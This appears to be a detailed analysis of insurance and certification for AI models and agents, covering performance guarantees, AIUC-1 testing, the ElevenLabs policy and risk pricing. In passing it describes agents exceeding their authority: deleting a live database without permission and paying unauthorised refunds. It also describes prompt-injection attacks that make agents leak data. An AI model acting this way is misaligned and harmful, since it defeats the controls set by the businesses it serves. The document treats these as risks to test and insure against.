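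Leung and colleagues rate model drift as insurable on all six of their criteria, one of which is that losses should be independent of each other. That rating seems generous for concept drift, since a fall in house prices, for example, affects every valuation model in the same market.

Monitoring also depends on how soon the model's predictions can be checked. A cardholder may report fraud within weeks, but a borrower can take years to default, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A one-year guarantee on a loan model may therefore have to rely on early signs such as missed payments.

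### An invented shortfall of $600,000

Suppose a developer guarantees that its model will read 95% of a client's invoices correctly, and agrees to pay the client $200,000 for each percentage point below that. At the end of the year, they check a sample and find that the model read 92% correctly. The developer owes the client $600,000 for the three-point shortfall, and the insurer reimburses the developer, less any retention.

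Nobody has to prove carelessness or add up the cost of the misread invoices. But the formula pays $600,000 whether the client lost $50,000 or $2 million. Insurers call this mismatch "basis risk". A guarantee can avoid it by paying the client's actual losses, though the client then has to prove them.

The result also depends on the size of the sample. If the parties check only 100 invoices, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 95% will score 92% or less about 13% of the time, and below 95%, which triggers some payment, about 38% of the time. The insurer would pay an average of about $171,000 per test even though the model was as accurate as guaranteed. But a model whose true accuracy is only 92% will score 95% or better in about 18% of such samples, and the client will then receive nothing. If the parties check 10,000 invoices, a 95% model has practically no chance of scoring 92%, and the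 average payment due to luck falls to about $17,000.

A larger sample does not help if the mix of invoices changes. Suppose the model reads 98% of typed invoices correctly but only 83% of handwritten ones. Its overall accuracy is 95% when a fifth of the invoices are handwritten. If that share rises to two-fifths, accuracy falls to 92% and the developer owes $600,000, even though the model reads each type as accurately as before.

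If the mix of invoices changed because the client's suppliers changed their habits, this is ordinary drift, and the guarantee should arguably pay. But the client could also cause the change by reading the typed invoices with cheaper software and sending the model only the difficult ones. The parties could keep this from triggering a payout by setting a separate threshold for each type of invoice. They could also adjust the score to the original mix, but that would remove cover for some genuine drift.

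### Deep Instinct and other customers

Most guarantees of this kind are private contracts, but Deep Instinct has published the terms of one. Deep Instinct (2021) announced it together with a ransomware warranty, both backed by a policy from the Munich Re group. The guarantee covers false positives, which are harmless files that the company's software wrongly flags as malware. A customer can claim only if the software produces more than 0.1 false positives per purchased device in each of two consecutive quarters. For a customer with 10,000 devices, that means more than 1,000 false positives each quarter.

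The payment is 25% of the annual subscription fee for a device, multiplied by the number of false positives above the threshold. If the fee is $30 and the customer has 1,200 false positives in a quarter, the 200 above the threshold are worth $7.50 each, or $1,500 in total. A customer might instead read the wording as 25% of the annual fees for all its devices. On that reading, six false positives above the threshold would reach the cap of 150% of the annual fees.

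To receive a payment under Deep Instinct's guarantee, the customer must also have deployed at least 75% of the devices it paid for, kept the software up to date, and given notice within three days of the end of the second bad quarter. It must then supply evidence about the false positives. Deep Instinct itself decides whether its product underperformed, and the insurer has to approve the payment. The customer is not insured under the policy and cannot claim from the insurer directly. The guarantee means the two sides don't have to argue over fault, but they could still disagree about many other points.

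Munich Re's *aiSure™* lists other customers, including LiveEO, which uses satellite images to detect deforestation, and Barkr, which values luxury goods that lenders accept as collateral. Barkr promises to pay the difference if one of its valuations is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise. This guarantee applies to each error, whereas Deep Instinct's applies only when the total passes a threshold. Mosaic offers AI developers up to €15 million of aiSure cover (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

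### Cover for companies that use AI

Munich Re sells separate cover, called Own Damages, to companies that use AI, whether they built the model or bought it. The policy pays for the company's own losses and does not involve a promise to a customer. In Munich Re's example, a car manufacturer uses AI for its final quality checks. If the error rate rises above the agreed level and the manufacturer sends out substandard cars, Munich Re covers the financial loss.

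Another example is a bank that wants to use its own model instead of human valuers to value homes for mortgages. Professional indemnity insurance had protected the bank when valuers overstated a price. Munich Re would cover the bank's losses if the AI made a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Applying that test requires deciding what a competent valuer would have done, which brings back much of the argument over fault that a numerical threshold avoids.

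Own Damages comes closer than a liability policy to filling the gap in first-party cover. The grocer with the surplus yogurt might be able to use it if the policy measured unsold stock, but probably not if it measured the share of orders the agent got wrong. (Munich Re also sells liability cover under the aiSure name, for example against discrimination claims, separately from HSB's policy for small businesses.)

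### Armilla's product warranty

Before it sold liability insurance, Armilla offered a close variant, a warranty backed at launch by Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer (Armilla, 2023). Armilla tests an AI product, and the buyer gets its licence fee back if the product later misses its agreed targets. The refund is easy to calculate but may be much smaller than the loss. A hospital that pays $100,000 for billing software and loses $1 million in rejected claims would recover only $100,000. Armilla's *AI Insurance* now describes the remedy more broadly, as compensation when a product misses the targets in the vendor's contract.

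One early customer, BUDDI AI, sells software that assigns billing codes to patients' charts. It guarantees hospitals that it will code more than 70% of charts automatically each month, at 95% accuracy. The 70% threshold matters because a vendor that promised only accuracy could meet its target by coding the easy charts and leaving the rest to hospital staff.

MKIII sells a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. Munich Re covers MKIII's losses from inaccurate predictions, and Armilla (2025) announced that it had evaluated and insured the same model. The two companies' public descriptions do not make clear whether they back the same guarantee or separate ones.

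Insurance Journal (2025) links Armilla's later liability policy to growing demand for broader protection than the warranty gave. Leung and colleagues found a similar difference in scope when they counted the AI threats each product is publicly claimed to cover, with 12 for aiSure and 30 for Armilla's liability policy.

### Generative AI and agents

Munich Re insured its first large language model in 2019. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, which Carrier Management (2024) dates to February 2024, explains how the company would adapt its guarantees to models that write text or make images. Adapting them is hard because such a model does many different jobs, most of which have no single correct answer.

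Munich Re limits the guarantee to one specified task, and the developer restricts the topics and format of the questions. The parties then define exactly what counts as a false answer or harmful content, and test the model on a representative sample. They can then count errors as they would for a fraud-detection model. The insurance pays only if the model misses its threshold and the errors have caused damage.

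Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* gives examples of the same approach, including a tool that reviews contracts, a chatbot for legal research, and an assistant for a bank's financial advisers. The warranty for the bank's assistant supports a promise that the assistant will resist attempts to make it break its rules or reveal sensitive data. This resistance is harder to test than ordinary accuracy because attackers invent new tricks and do not choose their questions at random.

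Many of these products run on a foundation model that another company can change without asking the developer. Munich Re proposes that it could pause the guarantee, change the threshold or change the price if it expects or detects a serious decline in the foundation model. Pausing protects the insurer from a risk that the developer does not control, but it could remove the cover when the customer is most likely to need it. A buyer should therefore find out who decides when a pause begins and whether errors before that date still count.

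Munich Re's current description of aiSure includes generative AI but does not mention agents. The company describes AI insurance as suited to "high frequency, low severity events", meaning many small errors that add up. An agent's worst mistakes, however, are often rare and severe. Suppose the terms in the invoice example applied to an agent that handles 10,000 refunds. Its owner would receive $600,000 if the agent got 800 refunds wrong by $20 each, a total loss of $16,000, but nothing if it got a single refund wrong by $600,000, because it would still be 99.99% accurate.

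A better metric in this case would be the amount of money wrongly refunded rather than the number of wrong decisions. The parties could measure this because a written refund policy gives a correct answer for most requests. This would work less well for an agent with a broad instruction such as "keep our servers running". There may be several good ways to do the job, and the agent changes the systems it works on, so past records do not show what would have happened if it had acted differently.

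A guarantee can also pay for a single serious event. Deep Instinct's ransomware warranty, for example, reimburses recovery costs after an attack that the company's software failed to stop, up to $3 million a year for the largest customers and no more than $1,500 for each infected device. The vendor of a coding agent could similarly promise to pay whenever the agent deleted a live database without permission. The trigger would be clear, but the insurer would struggle to estimate how often it would have to pay. If an agent completed 10,000 test tasks without deleting a database, its true rate of deletions could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30 a month for an agent that performs 100,000 tasks a month.

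## Certification-based cover: AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

A performance guarantee has to specify a level of performance, and nobody has a good figure for an agent that answers whatever a caller asks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) instead uses a list of safeguards, which it publishes as a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It tests agents against the standard, certifies those that pass, and arranges insurance for them. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices and voice agents, announced the first policy based on the standard.

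### The crash-test argument

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Goldman (2025) in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By September 2026 the company had raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026) in *AIUC $40m*.

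Kvist told Goldman that insurance matters because it "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". Insurers pay for failures, so they have a reason to learn what causes them and to insist on precautions. He notes that Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual fire insurer after a run of house fires, and that car insurers built crash-test standards. US insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, as Trout and colleagues also note. Kvist points out that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars, and he thinks AI agents need independent testing too. Safer agents would then get cheaper insurance, as cars with airbags do.

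The history shows that insurers can pay for useful safety work, but it is weaker support for AIUC's arrangement. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the best-known US crash-test body, which buys the cars it tests and sells no policies. AIUC, by contrast, is paid by the companies it tests and also sells them insurance. Cars also change little after they leave the factory, whereas a business can rewrite its agent's instructions the day after a test.

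The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser says in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the clearest reason for a developer to seek the certificate would be buyers asking for it. If he is right, most of the pressure for safety comes from customers rather than from cheaper premiums, and the standard could improve safety somewhat even if few certified companies bought a policy.

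Kvist's prediction that insurance for agents will be a $500 billion market by 2030 is best read as a founder's pitch. It is about a hundred times Deloitte's highest projection for 2032.

### What the standard requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent the text of AIUC-1 and its *Response to Consultation* on the use of AI by financial firms to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The 15 July release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements in six domains.

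| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop agents from acting beyond their authorised privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of software tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

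Each requirement has one or more controls, the specific safeguards an auditor looks for. Limebear counts 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, in an article for ElevenLabs, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. The agent's capabilities determine which controls apply, so a voice agent faces some requirements that a coding agent does not.

AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that might pay a refund it shouldn't. The business has to limit which payment tools the agent can use, cap the number or value of its transactions, and record every use of a tool. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval for sensitive actions is an optional, supplemental control.

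That choice matters for losses like the PocketOS deletion. AIUC-1 expects technical limits on the systems an agent can reach, which might have stopped a coding agent from sending a command to the live database. But it makes two other safeguards optional. One is a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts an agent's access to files, networks and credentials, and the other is human approval before a dangerous command. A certified agent could therefore still delete something important without asking anyone, if its permitted tools allowed it.

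The logging requirement would help after a loss. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that firms should rely on records of inputs, tool use, permissions and results, and treat a model's account of its own reasoning as unverified.

Under the two AIUC-1 requirements in the society domain, a company must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls, and advises buyers to look at the testing behind them.

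### Who does the testing, and what a pass means

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, describes the steps in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's staff first look for gaps between the standard and the company's safeguards and help the company close them. AIUC then tests the live system with attacks and difficult requests, looking for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and unsafe tool use. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the company meets the standard.

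Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor does, but AIUC states that it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the auditor's material. AIUC's account is more reliable because AIUC runs the scheme.

AIUC also decides which firms can audit, and a company seeking the certificate picks its auditor from those accredited. The accounting firm Sensiba received provisional accreditation during a "witness audit", a trial of its work, and announced full accreditation in November 2026.

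A certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, auditors repeat the full review every year, and AIUC can update the standard each quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, such as a deadline for repairs. Mindgard sells testing for AI systems, so it has an interest in persuading companies to test more often. Still, a buyer would want to know whether a failed test suspends the certificate, and an insured company would want to know whether it affects the policy.

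The standard requires outside tests of tool use, harmful output and invented answers at least every three months, but it sets no maximum failure rate. A pass therefore means only that an auditor found the required safeguards in place and that AIUC accepted the test results. AIUC says that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

### What ElevenLabs says it has insured

ElevenLabs announced that its agents had gone through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories, and that the resulting certificate had made the insurance possible. The company says its voice agents and their actions can now be insured "just like any other employee". The only concrete example it gives is an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist on 24 February, describes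 the policy as covering financial loss from hallucinations (false answers that a model makes up) and data leakage, and as backed by traditional insurers.

The comparison with an employee overstates what the policy is known to cover. Insurance for a company's staff usually takes several policies, as described earlier, and the public descriptions of the ElevenLabs policy do not mention most of the losses those policies cover. For example, they do not make clear whether it would pay if an agent booked 500 appointments on the wrong day but nobody received a false answer or lost any data.

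ElevenLabs appears to be the policyholder. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* says the company obtained the policy and that it covers the actions of ElevenLabs' agents "deployed by customers". Limebear also describes cover for customer-deployed agents. Neither source explains whether those customers can make a claim themselves.

The difference could decide who gets paid. Suppose a hotel chain's ElevenLabs voice agent tells 300 callers that breakfast is free, and the chain honours the promise at a cost of $90,000. If the policy protects only ElevenLabs, the chain has to show that ElevenLabs owes it money, and a liability cap in its contract may limit what it recovers. If the policy names customers as additional insureds, meaning others who share in the policyholder's cover, the chain might claim directly, though perhaps only if its guests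 had demanded the money. Or each customer may have to certify its own agent and buy its own policy. There is some support for this reading, because ElevenLabs invites customers to apply for certification and says that agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way there, which means they are not yet certified.

ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't name the insurer or give the policy's limit, retention, price or exclusions. It also leaves out what triggers a payment, the question that caused so much doubt about Armilla's policy. The limit is especially important because ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents. If all of them shared a limit of $25 million a year, the most Armilla offers one organisation, 25 claims of $1 million would use it up.

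### Whether it was the first

The announcement calls the policy "first-of-its-kind". TBPN Digest's broader claim, that it is the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent, is hard to defend because insurance for AI errors already existed, and some of it came with a certificate. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. *Armilla reveals purpose-built AI liability insurance amid rising legal and regulatory pressures* (Mixides, 2025) reported Armilla's liability policy nine months before ElevenLabs announced its own. By January 2026, Armilla said that its clients included companies using agentic AI in their core operations, and that each policy included an independent certification of the AI system.

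ElevenLabs's narrower claim is better supported. It says it was the first company to go live with an AIUC-1-backed policy covering AI voice agents, and no earlier example is apparent. But AIUC wrote the standard that defines this category, so being first in it is weak evidence that the cover is new. The new part seems to be the use of a public standard with repeated tests, which a vendor can show to its customers. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* lists AIUC, along with Armilla, among three Lloyd's coverholders with AI liability products, and treats certification as the feature that distinguishes AIUC.

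### What 5,835 tests can show

ElevenLabs published the number of tests but not how many its agents failed. Even if they failed none, the true failure rate could still be above zero.

If an agent fails each test independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all 5,835 is (1 − *p*) raised to the power 5,835. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 0.000513, or 1 in 1,950. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. An agent that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the tests are good evidence against any higher rate. (A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of tests.)

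One failure in 1,950 calls comes to about 510 failures per million calls. If each of ElevenLabs' three million agents took one call a day, there could be about 1,500 failures every day. The test results are consistent with that number, a far lower one, or zero. To show with the same confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million calls, AIUC would need about three million tests without a failure.

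The bound gets worse under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumed result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million calls at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,835 independent tests, no failures | 1 in 1,950 | 510 |
| 5,835 independent tests, 5 failures | 1 in 555 | 1,800 |
| 417 tests in one risk category, no failures | 1 in 140 | 7,200 |
| 300 truly different tests, no failures | 1 in 100 | 9,900 |

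The third row divides the tests equally among the 14 categories, though the real split is not public. The split matters if only one kind of failure would be expensive. For example, an insurer worried about data leaks learns little from a test of whether the agent will discuss politics.

The last row accounts for similarity between tests. Mindgard explains that the library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many variations on the same attack, such as one hidden instruction written in several languages. An agent that resists the first version will probably resist the next twenty, so those twenty add much less information than twenty new attacks would. The figure of 300 is invented, and nobody outside AIUC can say what the right figure is.

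These rates are also unreliable as forecasts because AIUC chooses difficult tests, while most callers want to change an appointment or ask about a bill. An agent that fails 1 in 500 attacks might fail a far smaller share of ordinary calls. But the rates could also understate the risk, because AIUC models its scenarios on past failures and a determined attacker will look for new ones. AIUC also helps clients fix weaknesses before it tests them. This makes the agents safer, but if a client fixes only the weaknesses the tests cover, its score will improve more than its safety.

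Every ElevenLabs customer writes its own instructions and connects its own systems, so a dental clinic's agent and a bank's agent can behave very differently on the same platform. AIUC says in its submission that neither a provider's certificate by itself nor an assessment of the foundation model alone shows that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. By that reasoning, the 5,835 tests are good evidence about ElevenLabs' platform and its standard safeguards, but much weaker evidence about the agent a given customer has built on it.

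An agent can also change after it is tested. AIUC says a financial firm should reassess an agent after changes such as a new model version, new instructions, new tools, wider permissions or a higher threshold for human approval. Many businesses make changes like these every month. If ElevenLabs replaced its underlying model the day after a quarterly test, customers could use the new one for almost three months, or roughly 900,000 calls at 10,000 a day, before AIUC's next scheduled test.

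Quarterly tests catch some of this, which is an advantage over a certificate based on one annual review. Four perfect rounds of 5,835 tests would also lower the upper bound to about 1 in 7,800. But adding the rounds together is valid only if the agent stayed the same all year, and the main reason for repeating the tests is that the agent has probably changed.

The tests are still useful to an insurer because they identify agents that fail often. An agent that leaks data in one attack out of ten is a bad risk, and a few hundred tests will expose it. But even large numbers of tests are poor at ruling out the rare, expensive failure that a business most wants to insure against.

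### AIUC's conflict of interest

For Zeltser, the most important question about the standard is how AIUC's business is set up. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certified companies become eligible for. Zeltser cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. A strict test could lose AIUC a certification fee and an insurance customer, and a demanding standard could attract fewer companies.

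The people outside AIUC who might correct this have interests of their own. Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged trust in SOC 2, a widely used report on how a company protects its customers' data. The company under review chooses its auditor and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", has a lot of say in what the auditor reviews. ElevenLabs also helps write the standard's voice requirements as a technical contributor. This is common when standards need specialist knowledge, but it means the insured company has influenced the requirements it is tested against.

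Limebear reports that Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified a voice agent built on ElevenLabs' platform in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time to configure the testing. The process may have been quick because the platform already met most of the requirements or because the check was undemanding, and only the detailed results could show which.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings turned out to be inflated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC itself would lose money on claims against certified agents. The reply is good as far as it goes, since an insurer that approves a dangerous agent has to pay the claims, whereas a rating agency did not have to pay when a bond it had rated highly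 defaulted. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues similarly for compulsory liability insurance, which would make insurers risk their own capital on their judgements of risk.

However, most of the capital at risk does not seem to be AIUC's. Mindgard describes AIUC as a managing general agent, with a licensed insurer paying the claims. This fits Insurance Thought Leadership's listing of AIUC as a coverholder and TBPN Digest's account of traditional insurers behind the policy. Mindgard also says that Beazley has been named as one such insurer, but this is less certain because it relies on media reports that Mindgard does not identify. It also doesn't show that Beazley backs the ElevenLabs policy.

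An MGA can still lose money when claims are high, because its contract may include a contingent commission, an extra payment that depends on how profitable the policies are. On a hypothetical policy with a $200,000 premium, suppose AIUC earns $40,000 in commission and another $10,000 if claims stay low. If the agent then causes a $5 million loss within the policy's limit, the insurer pays the $5 million, less any retention, while AIUC loses the $10,000 and keeps the $40,000. If AIUC had refused to certify the agent, it would have lost the full $50,000 and probably a certification fee. With these numbers, AIUC earns more on a single policy by certifying the agent.

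The incentive is stronger over several years, because an insurer that keeps paying claims on badly chosen agents will stop backing AIUC, leaving it with no insurance to sell. But liability claims can take years to arrive, and a young company may care more about growing quickly in the meantime. Rating agencies also had reputations to protect, but they still issued the inflated ratings.

AIUC's reply also applies only to companies that buy the insurance. Mindgard describes the certificate and the policy as separate products, so a company can be certified without being insured. If an agent with a certificate but no policy causes a disaster, AIUC's reputation suffers, but neither AIUC nor its insurers owe an insurance payout. Certification is spreading into new fields. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported in November that BlackLine, which makes accounting software,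 had become the first financial operations platform to be certified.

The standard has also gained an outside partner since Zeltser wrote that it rested on AIUC's own authority. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the certification as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The AICPA's involvement could make the auditors' work more credible, because accountants have professional rules on independence, but AIUC would still have an interest in the results of the tests it runs itself.

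Such certificates would matter more if insurers came to depend on them. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers could encourage insurers to consider making certain standards a minimum requirement for cover. A business might then have to pay AIUC or a rival for certification before it could insure its agents.

In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence across many firms at once. It also says an assessor's independence, conflicts of interest, testing methods and findings should be transparent. By that standard, a customer relying on the ElevenLabs certificate should be able to see how many of the 5,835 tests the agents failed and how much of a claim AIUC itself would pay.

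## Pricing AI agent risk without a loss history

Insurers can use decades of past claims to estimate what fires and car crashes will cost them, and set premiums accordingly. AI agents have produced few claims so far, and tests such as those behind AIUC-1 are better at identifying a bad agent than at showing how often a good one will cause an expensive loss. Insurers that cover agents therefore have to base much of the price on judgement.

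### From a claim rate to a premium

An insurer starts with the expected loss, the average amount it would pay if the same policy year were repeated many times. It calculates this by multiplying the number of claims it expects by the average amount it would pay per claim, which excludes the retention and anything above the limit. To set the premium, it then adds its expenses, the cost of the capital it holds for bad years, and a margin in case its estimates are wrong.

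A hypothetical retailer's AI customer service agent handles one million conversations a year. The insurer expects one claim per 200,000 conversations, or five claims a year. Each claim costs $20,000 and the retailer pays the first $5,000, so the insurer expects to pay $15,000 per claim, or $75,000 in total. If it wants to spend 60% of the premium on claims, it charges $75,000 divided by 0.6, which is $125,000. The other $50,000 covers expenses, capital and the margin.

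If the true rate is one claim per 50,000 conversations, four times the estimate, the insurer pays $300,000 on 20 claims. It could not blame bad luck, because if claims were independent and averaged five a year, the chance of 20 or more would be below one in a million.

Even a full year of claims would have left the claim rate uncertain. If the agent caused five claims last year, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 1.6 to 11.7 claims a year. The matching premiums range from about $40,000 to more than $290,000. Insurers normally narrow such a range by pooling claims data from many customers, but this works only if the customers' agents are alike.

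The insurer also needs to know how much claims vary in size. With a $5,000 retention, five claims of $20,000 cost the insurer $75,000. Four claims of $2,500 and one of $90,000 have the same average but cost it $85,000, because the policyholder pays only $2,500 of each small claim instead of $5,000. A limit of $50,000 per claim would reduce that $85,000 to $50,000.

### Why past claims are a poor guide

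Zhu says agent risk is hard to price by the usual methods because insurers have little loss data, the risk keeps changing, and many customers depend on the same suppliers. The changing risk makes the lack of data harder to fix, because old data become less useful while insurers are still collecting more.

According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that coding agents can complete without help doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, that length grows eightfold during a one-year policy. Lawsuits often take months or years to resolve, and many settle privately. An insurer studying settled claims in 2027 may therefore be learning about agents that ran on 2025 models.

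A better model may make fewer mistakes on the same work, so longer tasks don't necessarily mean more claims. But businesses also give better agents harder work and more authority, and insurers can't tell from old claims which effect will be larger.

Insurers have previously priced a dangerous technology with almost no loss history. Early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, which Trout and colleagues cite as an encouraging precedent. But an estimate can be the right order of magnitude and still be too low by a factor of four, as when the retailer's insurer expected five claims and received 20.

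### What underwriters use instead

Zhu proposes a framework with five layers. In the first two, the underwriter lists what the agent does, how many transactions it handles and what it can change, then assesses controls such as approval steps, logs and the ability to undo an action. The third layer is a library of loss scenarios, and the fourth estimates their cost from similar claims in older types of insurance. The fifth maps the suppliers that customers share, to help assess losses that could hit many policyholders at once.

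Older claims are most useful for estimating severity. A leaked customer list causes similar harm whether an agent or a clerk sent it, so the insurer can base its estimate on what past leaks cost. It has much less evidence for estimating how often an agent will leak one.

A set of invented scenarios for the retailer shows how the layers produce a price.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Cost to the insurer | Expected loss |
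|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the same false promise to many customers | 1 in 10 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Hidden instructions make the agent reveal customer records | 1 in 50 | $1.25 million | $25,000 |
| Dangerous product advice injures someone | 1 in 500 | $5 million | $10,000 |
| Total | | | $75,000 |

The total matches the earlier estimate, but it depends on guesses. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of a data leak is 1 in 50, as assumed here, or 1 in 20. At 1 in 20, the expected loss rises to $112,500 and the premium to $187,500.

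Permissions are easier to check. If the retailer restricts the agent to the current customer's account, a leak might cost $50,000 instead of $1.25 million. The expected loss then falls to $51,000 and the premium to $85,000. Zhu therefore wants prices to depend less on a company's revenue and more on whether its agent can move money, contact outsiders, change live systems, decide important cases, see sensitive data or control machines.

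Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two" that underwriters could ask about. An agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data, and either communicate externally or make important internal changes. An attacker who hides instructions in an email usually needs all three to steal data. The rule is sensible but hard to follow. For example, a customer service agent that reads emails, looks up accounts and sends replies does all three.

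Human approval should also lower the price, but only if the approver checks the requests. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how often people override the agent. If an approver has accepted 10,000 refunds in a row, the agent may be excellent, or the approver may have stopped reading the requests. The insurer could find out by inserting a few requests that should be rejected.

Trout and colleagues combine these factors in a schematic formula. It multiplies severity, the probability of an incident per unit of use, and the amount of use by factors for the system's design, the sector and accumulation risk, then divides the result by one minus the profit margin. A trading agent, for example, would have a higher sector factor than one that manages a shop's stock. The formula has no separate term for expenses, so the insurer would have to allow for them in the margin. The underwriter still has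 to estimate the values to put into the formula.

Insurers usually estimate exposure from revenue or staff numbers, which may not reflect a jump in AI use when a company moves from a pilot to full operation. If the retailer's agent handles two million conversations instead of one million, the insurer should expect $150,000 of claims, more than the $125,000 premium. If the insurer instead measured use and charged 12.5 cents per conversation, the premium would double to $250,000. Foundation model providers could report usage to insurers, much as devices in vans report mileage, if their customers agreed to share the data.

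Test scores can partly replace the missing data on claim frequency. Trout and colleagues recommend tests under realistic conditions to estimate how often a system fails, and red teaming to find out how badly it can fail. For groups of agents, they add chaos testing, which corrupts one agent's output to see whether the others catch the error or spread it. Unlike past claims, which average over many older systems, these tests measure the system the customer uses now.

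But not every failure found in a test would lead to a claim. If the retailer's agent gives a wrong answer in one conversation out of 500, it will give 2,000 wrong answers a year. The original price was based on five claims a year, or one for every 400 wrong answers. If one in 100 leads to a claim instead, the insurer gets 20 claims, even though the test measured the error rate perfectly. Insurers can learn that share only from experience with real customers and their claims.

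### Prices built from records of an agent's actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes "trace-economic underwriting", which prices each task using its trace (the record of the agent's messages and tool use), the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. Its premise is that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and cause large losses in a bank.

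Fixed rules score every action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when in the task it happens, and how clearly the logs would tie a loss to the agent. The score for how hard the action is to undo multiplies the others. Reading a file gets zero on this score, so it adds no risk, while a completed payment gets 0.9 and a permanent deletion gets 1. The rules then combine the action scores into one score for the task, giving extra weight to the most dangerous actions.

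In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs a date error and runs a migration (a bulk change) on a live database without a trial run. Nearly all the risk comes from the migration. The method converts the task's score into a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Adding 5%, a charge for very large losses and a $50 fee brings the premium to $12,324.

That is about 42% of the amount at stake, for a single job. Almost any company would do better to run a trial first or have someone check the migration. The example is a good argument for prevention but a weaker one for the price, because the 22.1% comes from a default curve the researchers chose, not from a count of failed migrations.

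For the main pricing test, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks for four types of customer. They compared trace-based prices with a single flat price for everyone who used the same product. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the price and the expected loss, whether the price was too high or too low. If one price is $1,000 too high and another is $3,000 too low, the error is $2,000. The error was $17,700 with the flat price and $569 with trace-based prices.

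The test compared prices with simulated expected losses, not paid claims. The simulator gave each task a hidden chance of failure and generated the agent's actions from it, with random noise, so the traces were designed to contain most of the information needed to estimate that chance. The flat price is also easy to beat, since an underwriter would do better just by charging banks more than retailers.

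In a test on 5,000 real coding runs, the trace-based risk score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is useful but modest, and the failures were unsolved coding tasks, not financial losses.

Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real coding traces to test whether risk scores could prevent losses. They measured the average loss in the worst 5% of tasks, which actuaries call CVaR95. Stopping for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the review's cost cut this average by 72%, to about $3,100, and sent 18.8% of tasks to review. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database change or payment sent 25.7% of tasks to review and left the average at about $5,000.

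Pricing did not contribute to the 72% cut. Better prices alone left the worst losses unchanged, because a premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer. The researchers also did not interrupt any live agents. They used real traces, but estimated the losses by their own rules and assumed how much each review would prevent.

An expert audit gives the rules some support. The reviewer accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, but fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss estimate in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The audit could show that the labels were reasonable, but not that the dollar amounts were right. Xu and colleagues say their results are evidence for comparing methods, not final insurance rates.

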